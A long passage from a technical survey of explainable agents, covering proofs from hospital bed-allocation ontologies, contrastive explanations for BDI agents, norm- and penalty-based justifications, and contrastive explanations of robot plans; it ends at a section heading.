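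When a conclusion does not follow from the ontology, there is no proof to put into words. Koopmann describes one remedy, abduction, which searches for facts that would make the conclusion follow if added. For a bed in an empty room, the result might be that the bed still needs a gender, an age group, a speciality and a level of care. This would be useful to tell an operator, who could then supply the missing facts. In the worst case, the list of missing facts grows exponentially with the size of the ontology, although existing software can handle many realistic ontologies. Koopmann leaves contrastive questions to future research on description logics.

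### Making room for exceptions

In OWL and SWRL, adding a statement never removes a conclusion. A new statement can only rule out some of the situations that were consistent with the earlier statements, and whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. This causes trouble when staff make an exception to a rule, because adding the exception doesn't remove the conclusion that the rule already supports.

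If the ward is full and a nurse puts patient2 in 101b anyway, the rules copy patient2's minimal care to 101b, then to room 101, then to 101a. Both beds then have two levels of care, minimal and semi-intensive, and the reasoner concludes that each bed is unsuitable for the patient in it. If the developers had limited each bed to one level of care, the data would contradict the ontology instead.

Defeasible rules avoid this because an agent accepts a conclusion only while it has no acceptable argument against it. The assistant recorded the nurse's exception for patient8 as another defeasible rule, which concludes that a bed is suitable. The agents can weigh this rule against the translated one without anyone rewriting the SWRL. Alcaraz Calero, Muñoz Ortega and colleagues (2012), in *A Non-Monotonic Expressiveness Extension on the Semantic Web Rule Language*, instead proposed extending SWRL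 itself so that new information could overturn its conclusions.

But after a rule is translated into an argumentation scheme, the agent still doesn't know when it shouldn't apply the rule. Many hand-written schemes come with critical questions, which are standard ways to challenge an argument. One such scheme lets an agent accept what an expert says about their own field. In an example from the knowledge-base paper, two doctors disagree about whether smoking causes cancer. An agent can ask whether each doctor is reliable, and reject a doctor's argument if it has information that the doctor isn't. A SWRL rule contains no such questions, so although the scheme made from it is called defeasible, the agent applies it as strictly as the original rule until someone adds an exception.

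The exception must also contradict the rule in a way the agent can detect. "Suitable" and "unsuitable" are separate relations in the ontology, and none of the 40 rules makes them opposites. In Engelmann's sample dialogue, the agents' code uses "not suitable" for one rejection and "unsuitable" for a later one, and only "not suitable" directly contradicts the nurse's "suitable". Unless developers connect the two relations, an agent could accept that the same bed is both suitable and unsuitable. Developers also have to decide whose rule takes precedence when rules conflict.

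### Keeping the answer short

The proof for 101b has only four steps, but its answer is eight sentences long. Koopmann reports that proofs from a large collection of OWL ontologies rarely had more than 20 steps. A 20-step proof is manageable for someone studying it in an ontology editor, but at two sentences per step, the operator would have to read 40 sentences.

One way to shorten a proof is to leave out what the user already knows. Koopmann describes Evee, an add-on for the ontology editor Protégé, which lets users mark the terms they know and takes this into account when generating a proof. An experienced nurse who knows that a room's level of care depends on its patients would only need to be told that patient1, in the same room, needs semi-intensive care and patient2 doesn't. A newcomer may need the longer version. Borgwardt (2024), in *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, notes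 that even a complete minimal set is sometimes not enough for novices.

Engelmann's sample dialogue spreads the proof over several turns. When the operator asks why bed 202b is unsuitable for patient8, the assistant gives only the last step, that patient8 is an adult and the bed belongs to the adolescent age group. The operator then asks why the bed belongs to that group, and the assistant answers that patient5, an adolescent, is in the same room. This second answer replaces the three copying rules with a single scheme that follows from them but isn't among the 40 rules. The scheme gives a much better answer, but developers would have to update it whenever they changed one of the three rules.

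A short answer can also leave out a second reason. In the dialogue about 202b, the assistant didn't report that patient8 needed intensive care and the bed was for minimal care until the nurse had waived the age rule. If the assistant had given both reasons together, the nurse could have seen that waiving the age rule wouldn't make the bed suitable. Listing every reason is not always practical, because the number of minimal sets for one conclusion can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology. But the four rules about unsuitability cover only four kinds of mismatch for a bed, so the assistant could check them all before it answers.

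### When agents use different ontologies

Patient5's age group is "Adolescent" in the sample dialogue but "Teenager" in the ontology's rules. This is probably a slip in translating the Portuguese, but two agents that used different words would have a problem. OWL doesn't assume that two names refer to the same thing or to different things, so a reasoner could not determine whether "Adolescent" and "Teenager" were the same group. It would find no age mismatch between a teenager and a bed for adolescents, but it couldn't prove the bed suitable.

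Somebody therefore has to align the ontologies by stating which terms correspond. The MAIDS framework builds on CooL-AgentSpeak, an extension of the agents' programming language that can call ontology-matching services to do this. Engelmann and colleagues assume in their formal dialogue rules that each agent has one ontology and has already aligned it with the others. Their bed example uses a single ontology, so it doesn't test how well the alignment works.

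Cases where two ontologies use the same word for different things are harder to notice. The bed ontology classes patients as adults from the age of 18. If a neighbouring hospital's ontology used 16, a program that matched terms by name would treat the two groups as one. The assistant might then explain that a bed was suitable because the patient and the bed were both "Adult", and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake.

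### What a separate ontology offers and what it costs

Engelmann and colleagues keep the 40 rules in a separate ontology rather than writing them straight into the agents, mainly so that developers can reuse existing ontologies when they build new agents. A shared ontology also gives the programs and the staff one vocabulary, as long as everyone sticks to it.

A separate ontology is also easier to inspect. Koopmann argues that if a bug-free reasoner reaches a false conclusion, the error must be in the ontology, where people can find and fix it. An older version of SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, implied that amputating a finger was a kind of hand amputation. It contained about 300,000 statements, but finding a minimal set that implies the false conclusion narrows such a search to a few. Hospital staff could trace a wrongly rejected bed to a faulty rule in the same way.

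The evidence for reuse is mixed. According to Engelmann, other developers use the connecting software, Onto4JaCa, to query ontologies in donnaMAMi, a motivational agent for the domain of psychology and domestic violence. But the bed ontology was harder to reuse. For a trial with real hospital data, the team used an ontology with 20 classes and 12 rules, far smaller than the original. One rejection in the trial's log depended on a patient's coverage being for a ward when the bed was in intensive care, and none of the original 40 rules involves coverage.

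Every addition takes work. If a hospital wanted the assistant to consider infections, the existing pattern would require three copying rules and a rule for unsuitability. The developers would also have to change the rule for suitability, write a sentence template for each new rule, and find a reliable source of infection data. Someone who knows the hospital's policy would then need to check all of this. Infections might not fit the pattern, since two patients with the same infection may be able to share a room even though patients with different infections can't.

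Over time, rules also stop matching practice. Staff who tried an early version found that it sometimes gave reasons they didn't use themselves. The proof behind such an answer can be correct even though it uses the wrong rules. The agents also keep the translated rules after each query so that they can reason with them later. If staff corrected the ontology, an agent might go on using its old copy unless the developers replaced it.

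A separate ontology therefore makes most sense when several programs need the same rules and someone is responsible for updating them. For one assistant with a dozen stable rules, it may be simpler to write the rules as argumentation schemes directly in the agent's code, and they can still produce the same kind of answer.

### When the proof is the real reason

In Ferreira and colleagues' account, the explanation for 101b is faithful because the reasoner's proof is what led the assistant to reject the bed.

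The larger system in Engelmann's thesis is more complicated, because two other programs also judge allocations. A validator checks the operator's plan against conditions written in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. The optimiser turns restrictions from the hospital's database into arithmetic. For example, to stop patients of different genders from sharing room 112, it requires for every pair of patients that

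x₁ + x₂ + |g₁ − g₂| / 2 ≤ 2

Here x₁ is 1 if the first patient is in the room and 0 otherwise, x₂ works the same way for the second patient, and g₁ and g₂ are number codes for their genders. If both patients are in the room, the first two terms add up to 2, so any difference between the codes breaks the limit. If only one is there, the codes can differ without breaking it.

The ontology expresses much the same policy through its rules for copying gender and for mismatched gender. The hospital's rules can therefore exist in several places, and changing one copy doesn't change the others. If the validator rejects a plan under an old condition and the assistant then queries the ontology to find out why the bed is unsuitable, the ontology might return a proof based on a different rule, or no proof at all. Without a proof, the assistant couldn't explain a rejection it had just announced.

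Developers can prevent this by letting the reasoner make the decision, or by generating the validator's conditions and the optimiser's constraints from the ontology. If they keep separate copies, they can at least run all of them on the same patients and beds and investigate disagreements. The assistant should also record which program rejected a bed. If the validator rejected it, the faithful answer is the condition that failed, and the assistant can offer the ontology's proof as a further reason to agree with the rejection.

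## Answering "why" from an agent's beliefs, goals and rules

A proof can explain why bed 101b is unsuitable for patient2, but an operator may also ask why the assistant took an action, such as querying the ontology before it replied. An agent acts to achieve a goal and often could have achieved it in other ways, so the answer has to cover goals and choices as well as facts. BDI agents suit such questions because their programmers write down the goals, the plans for reaching each goal, and the conditions for using each plan.

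In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues answer "why" questions from an agent's beliefs, goals and rules. They borrow their categories from Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their own behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are positive or negative attitudes to an action or its result. Winikoff and colleagues represent valuings as the agent's preferences among options.

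### The tree of goals and plans

The method works on a goal-plan tree, which lays out every way the agent could achieve a goal. In the paper's example, the agent is an academic looking for coffee at another university:

```
Get coffee (choose one)
    Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
        Get a staff card (choose one)
            Get own card, if the agent has one
            Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
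        Go to the kitchen
        Get coffee from the machine
    Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
        Go to the office, get a pod, make coffee
    Shop coffee, if the agent has money (in order)
        Go to the shop, pay, get coffee
```

The lowest entries in the tree are actions, and each can have preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects. The tree covers only what the agent could have done, so the program also needs a log of the agent's actions and information about which conditions held when the agent made each choice.

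### Collecting the reasons for one action

Suppose the agent bought coffee at the shop, and someone asks, "Why did you pay at the shop?" The program collects its reasons like this:

1. It checks that the payment is in the log. If the agent never paid, the question makes no sense and the program reports that.
2. It collects the beliefs that made the payment possible, including those behind earlier steps. Here, the agent had money.
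3. At each choice on the way to the payment, it adds the condition that allowed the chosen option and the conditions that ruled out others. If Ann was out, for example, the agent couldn't get office coffee.
4. For each option that was open but not taken, it adds a preference, such as preferring shop coffee to kitchen coffee.
5. It adds any later step that depended on the payment. The agent paid in order to get the coffee.
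6. It adds the goals above the payment in the tree, but skips the "choose one" goals, because "I wanted shop coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".
7. It adds failed attempts. If the agent had first walked to Ann's office and found that Ann had left for a meeting, the answer would mention this.

The running time grows linearly with the size of the tree. A second algorithm then puts the reasons into English. One sample answer gives four reasons: the agent had money, the shop had the best coffee and quality mattered most, the agent needed to pay to get the coffee, and it wanted shop coffee.

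The wording can be one-sided. When the developers make price as important as quality, the sample answer is now that the shop is better on quality and distance. It omits that the shop is the most expensive option, which somebody checking the agent's spending would want to know. In another example, the program mentions a drawback, explaining that the agent chose kitchen coffee despite its poorer quality because it was cheaper and closer.

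Explanations that cite preferences can also be unfaithful to how the agent chose. The basic method in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) infers preferences from the agent's choices. If kitchen coffee was available and the agent went to the shop, the method infers that it preferred the shop. But an agent might take the first usable plan in its program file. "I preferred the shop" would then present the order in which a developer wrote the plans as a preference. MYCIN's rule order similarly had no medical rationale. The answer is faithful if the developers label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and the agent chooses by those labels.

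### Adding a foil

Winikoff's 2026 paper extends the method to questions of the form "Why did you do X instead of F?" It uses the foil, F, to filter the full answer. The program finds both actions in the tree and follows their branches upwards until they meet. The foil is valid only if the branches meet at a "choose one" goal, each action could have come first in its own branch, and the agent did not do F.

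The filter then removes reasons that X and F share:

| Kind of reason | Full answer | Answer with a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Those above X, except "choose one" goals | Only those that are not also above F |
| Preconditions | Those of X and of earlier actions | Only those of X |
| Conditions that allowed the chosen options | All those on the way to X | Only those below the point where the branches meet |
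| Ruled-out options and preferences | Those at every choice on the way to X | Those at the choice where the branches meet, and at later choices |

This version leaves out failed attempts and the later steps that an action prepares for. Winikoff also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that X is the first thing that surprised the user. This assumption is reasonable for someone watching the agent, but less so for a nurse who reads the log at the end of a shift and asks about the last entry.

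Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee there. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six reasons:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

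If the user asks why the agent didn't get a colleague's card instead, the only remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

A foil from a distant branch may not remove any reasons. If the user asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the rules keep all six reasons, because the branches meet only at the top of the tree. One of the six is the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. The user also gets all six after asking a plain "why", because the program has to guess the foil and combines the answers for every valid one.

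### How much shorter the answers become

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length once the full answer had more than ten reasons, so the difference grew with the length of the full answer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

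The test counts reasons, not words, and the conditions in the random trees are arbitrary. It therefore shows that the filter removes a lot, but not that it keeps the reasons a user needs. Answers from the same paper about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone give a better idea of that:

| Action | Full answer | Contrastive answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot mixes the batter by hand | It wants to make pancake mix, it wants to make pancakes, and it has no mixer | It has no mixer |
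| The robot flips a pancake with a spatula | The first side is ready, it wants to cook pancakes, it wants to make pancakes, and it has a spatula | It has a spatula |
| The drone flies towards a charging station | Its battery is low, its goal is to support search and rescue, it is not at the station, and it has no new requests | It was not at the station |

The short answer works well for the batter, since anyone watching already knows that the robot is making pancakes. For the spatula, the foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready. Someone who wondered why the robot didn't wait longer would need that fact.

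The drone's answer is worse because the filter removed the most useful fact, the low battery. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, so an onlooker would probably want to know why it was leaving. But the foil was charging the battery, and the filter removed the low battery because it is a reason both to charge and to fly to the charger. If the foil had been guiding the rescuer, the low battery would probably have stayed in the answer. In Winikoff's survey, participants tended to prefer the full answers for the spatula and the drone. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

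### Explaining before anyone asks

A robot can also try to predict what will surprise people. In an example from Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, a user asks a robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but first goes to open the dishwasher, because it can't open the door while holding anything.

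For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects to follow it. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set, so it doesn't give the same explanation every time. Developers can fill in obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it, and keep separate sets for different users. The explanation includes the conditions attached to the robot's current plan and to the larger plans it is part of, along with any upcoming actions meant to change those conditions.

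This very simple model of the user is based only on pairs of actions, so the robot would stay silent if it did something familiar in a situation where that made no sense. One explanation also counts as enough, even if the user was out of the room or has forgotten it.

### Finding the moment when the alternative failed

Winikoff's answers give the condition that ruled out the foil, but not when the agent learned of it. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari look for that moment in the agent's log. The log must record each belief and goal the agent adds or drops, each plan it selects and each action it takes. It must also include the plans themselves, with their conditions.

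In the main example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan first finds the plan that led to the order. It then searches the agent's plans for one that includes getting a beer from the fridge. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot used. Next, it lists the conditions that this alternative plan required and the robot's plan did not. Finally, it searches backwards through the log for the event that made each of those conditions false.

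Here, the missing requirement is beer in the fridge. According to the log, the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge when it reached it. A user can check such an entry, which could reveal a faulty sensor if the beer was there all along.

The event can still be too close to the outcome to explain much. In another test, a car turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. Ex-Plan traces the left turn to the moment the car dropped its belief that the route went right, which almost repeats the question. The real reason was a report of heavy traffic, which came earlier in the log. Ex-Plan can sometimes follow links back to an earlier cause, but only if the log contains those links.

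Davies and Esfandiari tested their method on three small scripted scenarios and describe several gaps. If both plans were possible, the log must also record why the agent picked one over the other. The method can also miss conditions that the agent derives by rules instead of storing as beliefs. This would matter for the bed assistant, since "101b is unsuitable" is a derived conclusion. Its developers would have to log each change in the reasoner's conclusions as well as in the facts.

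### Answering from rules and priorities

Some agents choose what to do by trying to break as few rules as possible. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, give the example of a robot shopping for someone who wants glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. One rule forbids it to leave the shop with anything it hasn't bought, and a less important rule requires it to leave with everything its user wants.

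They write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually be true:

```
<o>. G not (leave and holding(o) and not bought(o))
<o>. F (leave and holding(o))
```

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The `<o>` at the start means that the robot counts the objects for which it breaks the rule. Each rule has a weight, *w*, and a priority. If a course of action breaks rule *i* for *vᵢ* objects, its penalty at a given priority is the sum of *wᵢvᵢ* over the rules with that priority. The robot compares penalties at the highest priority first and uses lower priorities only to break ties, so no number of forgotten items can justify a theft.

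| Course of action | Items stolen (priority 1) | Items left behind (priority 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave (what the robot did) | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses without paying | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |

When the user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the program works out a course of action in which it would have, and compares the costs. The robot replies that it could have done so, but would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done it, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. To the last question, the robot answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This ranking is based on the costs, but the robot doesn't give the figures.

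If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the robot corrects the premise and says that it bought the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, it says that this was impossible. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have avoided this without breaking more important rules, for instance by buying the watch instead. When two beds are equally good, the bed assistant should likewise be able to say that it could have picked the other one, instead of finding a reason to favour its choice.

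Kasenberg and colleagues present their system as a working form of Langley's justified agency. The justification is faithful because it cites the same rules and priorities that the robot used to decide what to do. But Kasenberg and colleagues assume that every action has only one possible result. In a hospital, where new patients may arrive at any time, one alternative plan could lead to many outcomes, and the agent would have to compare all of them.

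### Answering from penalties

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, July 2026) describes a similar method and tests it on a program that schedules nurses. The program has 20 policies, which it can break for a penalty. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points, plus 1 for each missing nurse, so scheduling one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, as does splitting up a nurse's weekly days off.

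The user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda had 3 February off. The program adds a constraint that forbids this outcome, runs the scheduler again, and checks the penalties in the new schedule. Zelda prefers a weekly break that starts on a Saturday, and 3 February was a Saturday. The new schedule breaks that preference, so the program gives the preference as the reason for the day off.

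This works neatly because the original schedule didn't have to break any policies. On a busier ward, some penalties would appear in both schedules, and the program should report only the differences.

Another question is why Howard did not work the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences, so the scheduler has to search through everyone else's, and it can't finish in a reasonable time. The program stops after five seconds without a new schedule and uses the latest one. In that schedule Yanni works nights, although she prefers days. The answer is that all possible schedules with Howard on the day shift would break policies. It gives Yanni's preference as an example and adds that other schedules might break different policies.

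But the scheduler hadn't finished its search, so it hadn't shown that every such schedule breaks a policy. There might be one that puts Howard on the day shift and suits everybody. It would be more accurate to say that the best schedule the scheduler found in the time available had this problem.

The answers also leave out the points, so they don't show a manager how the scheduler weighs staffing against nurses' preferences. A shift with one nurse too few adds 6 points to the total, while three ignored preferences add 9. If the scheduler minimises the total, it would leave a shift one nurse short to avoid ignoring three nurses' preferences. Kasenberg and colleagues' separate priorities would prevent this. If the answers included the points, a manager could decide whether the hospital wanted this trade-off.

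Norms can also go directly into a BDI agent's goal-plan tree. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, use the example of a commuter who must have a ticket on public transport or risk a fine. They turn the norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. Each plan carries its consequences, such as the price of the ticket or the possible fine and loss of reputation. The paper is about making decisions and doesn't add a way to explain them. But because the result is an ordinary goal-plan tree, the method from the coffee example could probably explain why an agent bought a ticket or chose to risk the fine.

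### Making mental states searchable

A log lists events in order, but it may not connect them. It might record that an agent gained a belief at 10:15 and adopted a goal a moment later, but not that the belief led to the goal. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for describing what goes on inside an agent, including these connections.

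The ontology has 22 classes and 71 relations. The classes include beliefs, desires, intentions, plans and the mental processes that produce them. A belief can motivate a desire, an intention can fulfil that desire, and the intention can specify a plan. The `Justification` class links any of these to the evidence or rationale behind it. Each mental state can have a start and end time.

The developers designed the ontology around 18 competency questions, including which beliefs motivated a desire, what triggered a mental process, what justifies a mental state, and which mental states were valid at a given time. Someone investigating a bed allocation could use the last question to find out what the assistant believed about room 101 when it made a suggestion, even if the facts had changed since. With a plain log, they would have to replay every change up to that moment and guess at the connections.

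In one example, a banking app notifies an agent that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. The notification triggers a process that creates a belief about the request. The belief motivates a desire to pay Ghadeh, which triggers another process that creates an intention to pay. A query can trace this chain back from the payment to the notification.

However, GPT-4o wrote this chain from a description of the scenario, so it isn't a record of an agent's reasoning. The chain also contains a loop, because it lists the intention to pay as one of the triggers of the process that created that intention. A query about what triggered the process would return both the desire and the intention. GPT-4o also wrote the published example of a `Justification`, which gives its reason as a sentence of ordinary text in a comment. A program can find the sentence but can't check the reasoning in it.

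The ontology therefore adds links, times and a shared vocabulary, but the agent has to fill them in while it reasons. If a language model adds them afterwards, the record may be easy to search but misrepresent the agent's reasoning. Zuppiroli and colleagues also describe how the ontology fits SEMAS, a platform for rule-based agents. An earlier version supplied beliefs to SEMAS agents from a database of about 100,000 statements about Italian researchers and their co-authors. This setup is closer to what a hospital would need, but its aim was to find promising affiliations for researchers, not to answer questions about the agents' decisions.

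### Agents whose reasons nobody wrote down

All these methods need an agent whose reasons are already written down as goals, plans, rules or penalties. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) shows how easily an agent can fail to meet this requirement. It describes a robot that helps an elderly person by, for example, bringing medication or calling an overseer if the person refuses it. Ethicists judged which of two actions was better in a set of cases, and a learning program derived a general principle from their judgements. A decision tree scores each of the robot's six actions on seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and the robot uses the principle to rank the actions.

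People can read both a decision tree and a principle of this kind, but the robot could not explain its choices. It had no description that a program could use to answer questions about how the situation, the scores and the ranking led to an action. The researchers had to write this knowledge in a formal language before they could build explanations from it.

Written reasons can also be wrong. In two of Winikoff's drone examples, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full answer gives its task as guiding a rescuer. Software produced the reasons and a person put them into English, so the mistake could have come from the goal-plan tree or from the wording. The contrastive answers are shorter and happen to leave out the task, so the error doesn't appear in them.

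The bed assistant has written reasons for only some of what it does. Its plans could explain that it asked the optimiser for a suggestion because an operator wanted a bed for patient8 and the assistant had a plan for handling such requests. But the goal-plan tree would end at the call to the optimiser, so it couldn't explain the choice of 201a.

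## Answering "why not something else?" for planners and learned behaviour

An optimiser has no beliefs or goals to report, but the bed assistant can still find out what would have happened if the optimiser had picked another bed. When the operator asks, "Why 201a and not 103a?", the assistant can use the nurse scheduler's method: add a constraint that puts patient8 in 103a, run the optimiser again on the same ward data, and compare the two allocations. If the new allocation scores worse, the assistant can answer with the difference. If it scores the same, 103a would have done just as well. If no allocation satisfies the added constraint, putting patient8 in 103a conflicts with another constraint.

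### Turning a question into a constraint

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, give a general scheme for planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The planning model, Π, contains the possible actions with their conditions and effects, the objects, the starting state, the goal and a measure of cost. The user's question supplies a constraint, φ, which any given plan either satisfies or doesn't. Adding the constraint to the model gives a new model:

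Π′ = Π × φ

Every plan for Π′ must be a valid plan for Π that also satisfies φ. The same planner solves Π′, and the user compares the new plan with the original. The user can then add a second constraint, giving (Π × φ₁) × φ₂, or go back to an earlier model and try a different constraint.

The scheme covers seven kinds of question, which the researchers took from questions people asked about plans. Users can ask why a plan includes or omits an action, why it uses one action instead of another, and why actions happen in a certain order or at a certain time. The program writes each constraint in PDDL, the planning language that the hospital's validator also uses.

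The changes to the model are small. To force an action into the plan, the program adds a marker that becomes true when the action happens and makes it part of the goal. To forbid an action, it adds a marker that starts true, becomes false if the action happens, and must be true at the end. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model. The user then sees both plans side by side, with added, removed and rescheduled actions in different colours.

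### A delivery with two robots

In the paper's example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between six shelves in a ring. These are the travel times in minutes:

```
shelf 1 -4- shelf 2 -8- shelf 3 -5- shelf 4 -1- shelf 5 -3- shelf 6 -4- shelf 1
```

Jerry starts at shelf 3 with pallet 1, which has to go to shelf 6. Tom starts at shelf 5. Pallet 2 has to go from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't do this while holding a pallet. Only one robot fits at a shelf.

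The cost of a plan is its duration. In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. This takes 20.003 minutes. (The thousandths come from tiny gaps that the planner leaves between actions.) The user can then ask questions like these:

| Question | Added constraint | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | Tom loads pallet 2 at some point | 23.502 minutes |
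| Why does Tom go on from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | Tom never makes that move | 23.502 minutes |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 1 so early? | Tom does it at least 8 minutes later | 27.501 minutes |
| Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 at shelf 1 between minutes 11 and 13? | Jerry does so | None exists |

If Tom carries pallet 2, Tom has to go back to shelf 6 to fetch it. Jerry must wait at shelf 5 until Tom has gone, which adds about three and a half minutes.

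Tom goes to shelf 2 to get out of Jerry's way, though the trip looks like a waste of time because Tom has no task there. When the user forbids it, the planner returns the same slower plan in which Tom carries pallet 2. The program doesn't explain the reason for the trip, so the user has to work it out from the two plans and their costs.

### When the planner finds no plan

The last question in the table asks for something impossible. Jerry needs at least 12 minutes to get from shelf 3 to shelf 1, and unloading takes another 1.5, so it can't finish by minute 13. This arithmetic would be a good answer, but the user learns only that there is no plan. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining unsolvable problems to other research.

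The answer "There is no plan" can also mislead. Suppose the user asks why Tom set up shelf 6 instead of loading pallet 2 at that moment. For this kind of question, the program keeps everything that happened earlier, swaps the one action and plans from there. Jerry has already loaded pallet 1 by then, so both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf set up, and neither could put its pallet down. The user might conclude that Tom can't carry pallet 2 at all, although the first row of the table shows that Tom can if the robots set up the shelves first.

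The planner may also run out of time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from three standard planning domains, and the planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Nobody had shown that those 86 were unsolvable. As with the nurse scheduler, the accurate reply would be that the planner found no such plan in the time available.

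Most questions added little planning time, with a median increase of under four seconds for each original problem. In another test, the researchers added up to twelve constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. After the twelfth, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes.

### Following the constraint without using it

A planner can satisfy a constraint without serving the user's purpose. When the user asks why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has Tom set it up and then carry on much as before. The new plan takes 23.004 minutes, and neither robot uses the shelf. Comparing it with the original plan makes the user's suggestion look useless, even if the user had a sensible reason for it.

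Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter version in which the suggested action must contribute to the goal. The planner then had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again. This plan takes 29.003 minutes and passes the stricter test because the pallet's route to its destination now goes through shelf 4, but the robots could still skip the detour. It may be better to ask the user what the shelf is for.

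Sometimes the user's suggestion improves the plan, and the right answer to "why not do it my way?" is then that the user's way is better. In one example, adding a single constraint cut the duration of a plan for stacking crates by about a third, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time.

The comparison doesn't reveal how the planner reached its decision, because the planner may never have considered the user's alternative. "Tom didn't load pallet 2 because that would take longer" is a good justification for the original plan, but it is a faithful explanation only if the planner rejected the alternative for that reason.

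The method has since spread to other kinds of planning. For example, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) includes a contrastive tool for domains in which some quantities change continuously.

### Comparing plans with an ontology

A robot asked for a drink may already have two valid plans, such as bringing tea from the microwave or bringing cola from the fridge. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology for comparing such plans and an algorithm that puts the differences into words.

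The ontology represents a plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks. Developers can add other qualities, such as the robot's share of the work.

| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 6 | 27 | 27 seconds |
| Bring cola | 8 | 59 | 59 seconds |

OWL can't express that 27 is a better cost than 59, so the ontology treats each plan's cost as an individual with a number attached. A rule outside OWL compares the numbers and records that the tea plan's cost has a better value than the cola plan's and that the tea plan is cheaper. Similar rules classify a plan as faster if it takes less time and shorter if it has fewer tasks.

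Another rule classifies one plan as better than another only if it is better on every quality. If one plan is cheaper but slower, the rule classifies neither as better. The same is true if one plan is cheaper and faster but both have the same number of tasks. Developers can replace this rule with one that gives the qualities different weights.

For the drinks, the robot concludes that bringing tea is better. Someone who wanted cola may not care, because none of the three qualities covers what people like to drink. The researchers suggest that a robot could use the comparison to ask the person which plan they prefer.

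### Selecting the differences with ACXON

The algorithm, ACXON, starts from the two plans and collects facts linked to them in the robot's knowledge base. The user or developer chooses one of three levels of detail:

- Level 1 has only facts that link the two plans directly, such as that one is cheaper.
- Level 2 adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and the relations between them, such as which cost is better.
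- Level 3 adds facts about those tasks and qualities, such as the cost figures and the order of the tasks.

ACXON then removes facts that both plans share, such as a common task. It groups the remaining facts by relation and joins them with words like "while" and "which". The level 3 answer about the drinks begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'", lists the tasks that differ, and gives the costs as 59 and 27. A language model could make this wording easier to read.

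Even the level 3 answer doesn't explain that the cola costs more because it is further away. To include this, the developers would have to add distances to the knowledge base and link them to the costs.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared ACXON with AXON, an earlier algorithm that describes one plan at a time. They ran both on 30 pairs of plans from three planning domains and estimated how long the answers would take to hear at 160 words a minute:

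| Level | AXON, run on each plan | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 171 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 3 | 783 seconds | 259 seconds |

At level 3, ACXON used 91 facts on average and AXON used 306. At level 1, ACXON's answers are longer because they include the comparison, while AXON's contain only the fact that both things are plans.

Users don't want to listen to a robot for over four minutes, and even level 2 is too long for most conversations. Some plans had more than 50 actions, which made the problem worse. The proposed solution is to restrict the answer to the plans' qualities, which reduces the number of facts in the drinks example from 15 to 7.

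The test may underestimate how much ACXON can leave out, because each pair consisted of plans for two different problems in the same domain. Two plans for the same problem would probably have more in common, so ACXON could leave out more.

### Giving a learned policy a causal graph

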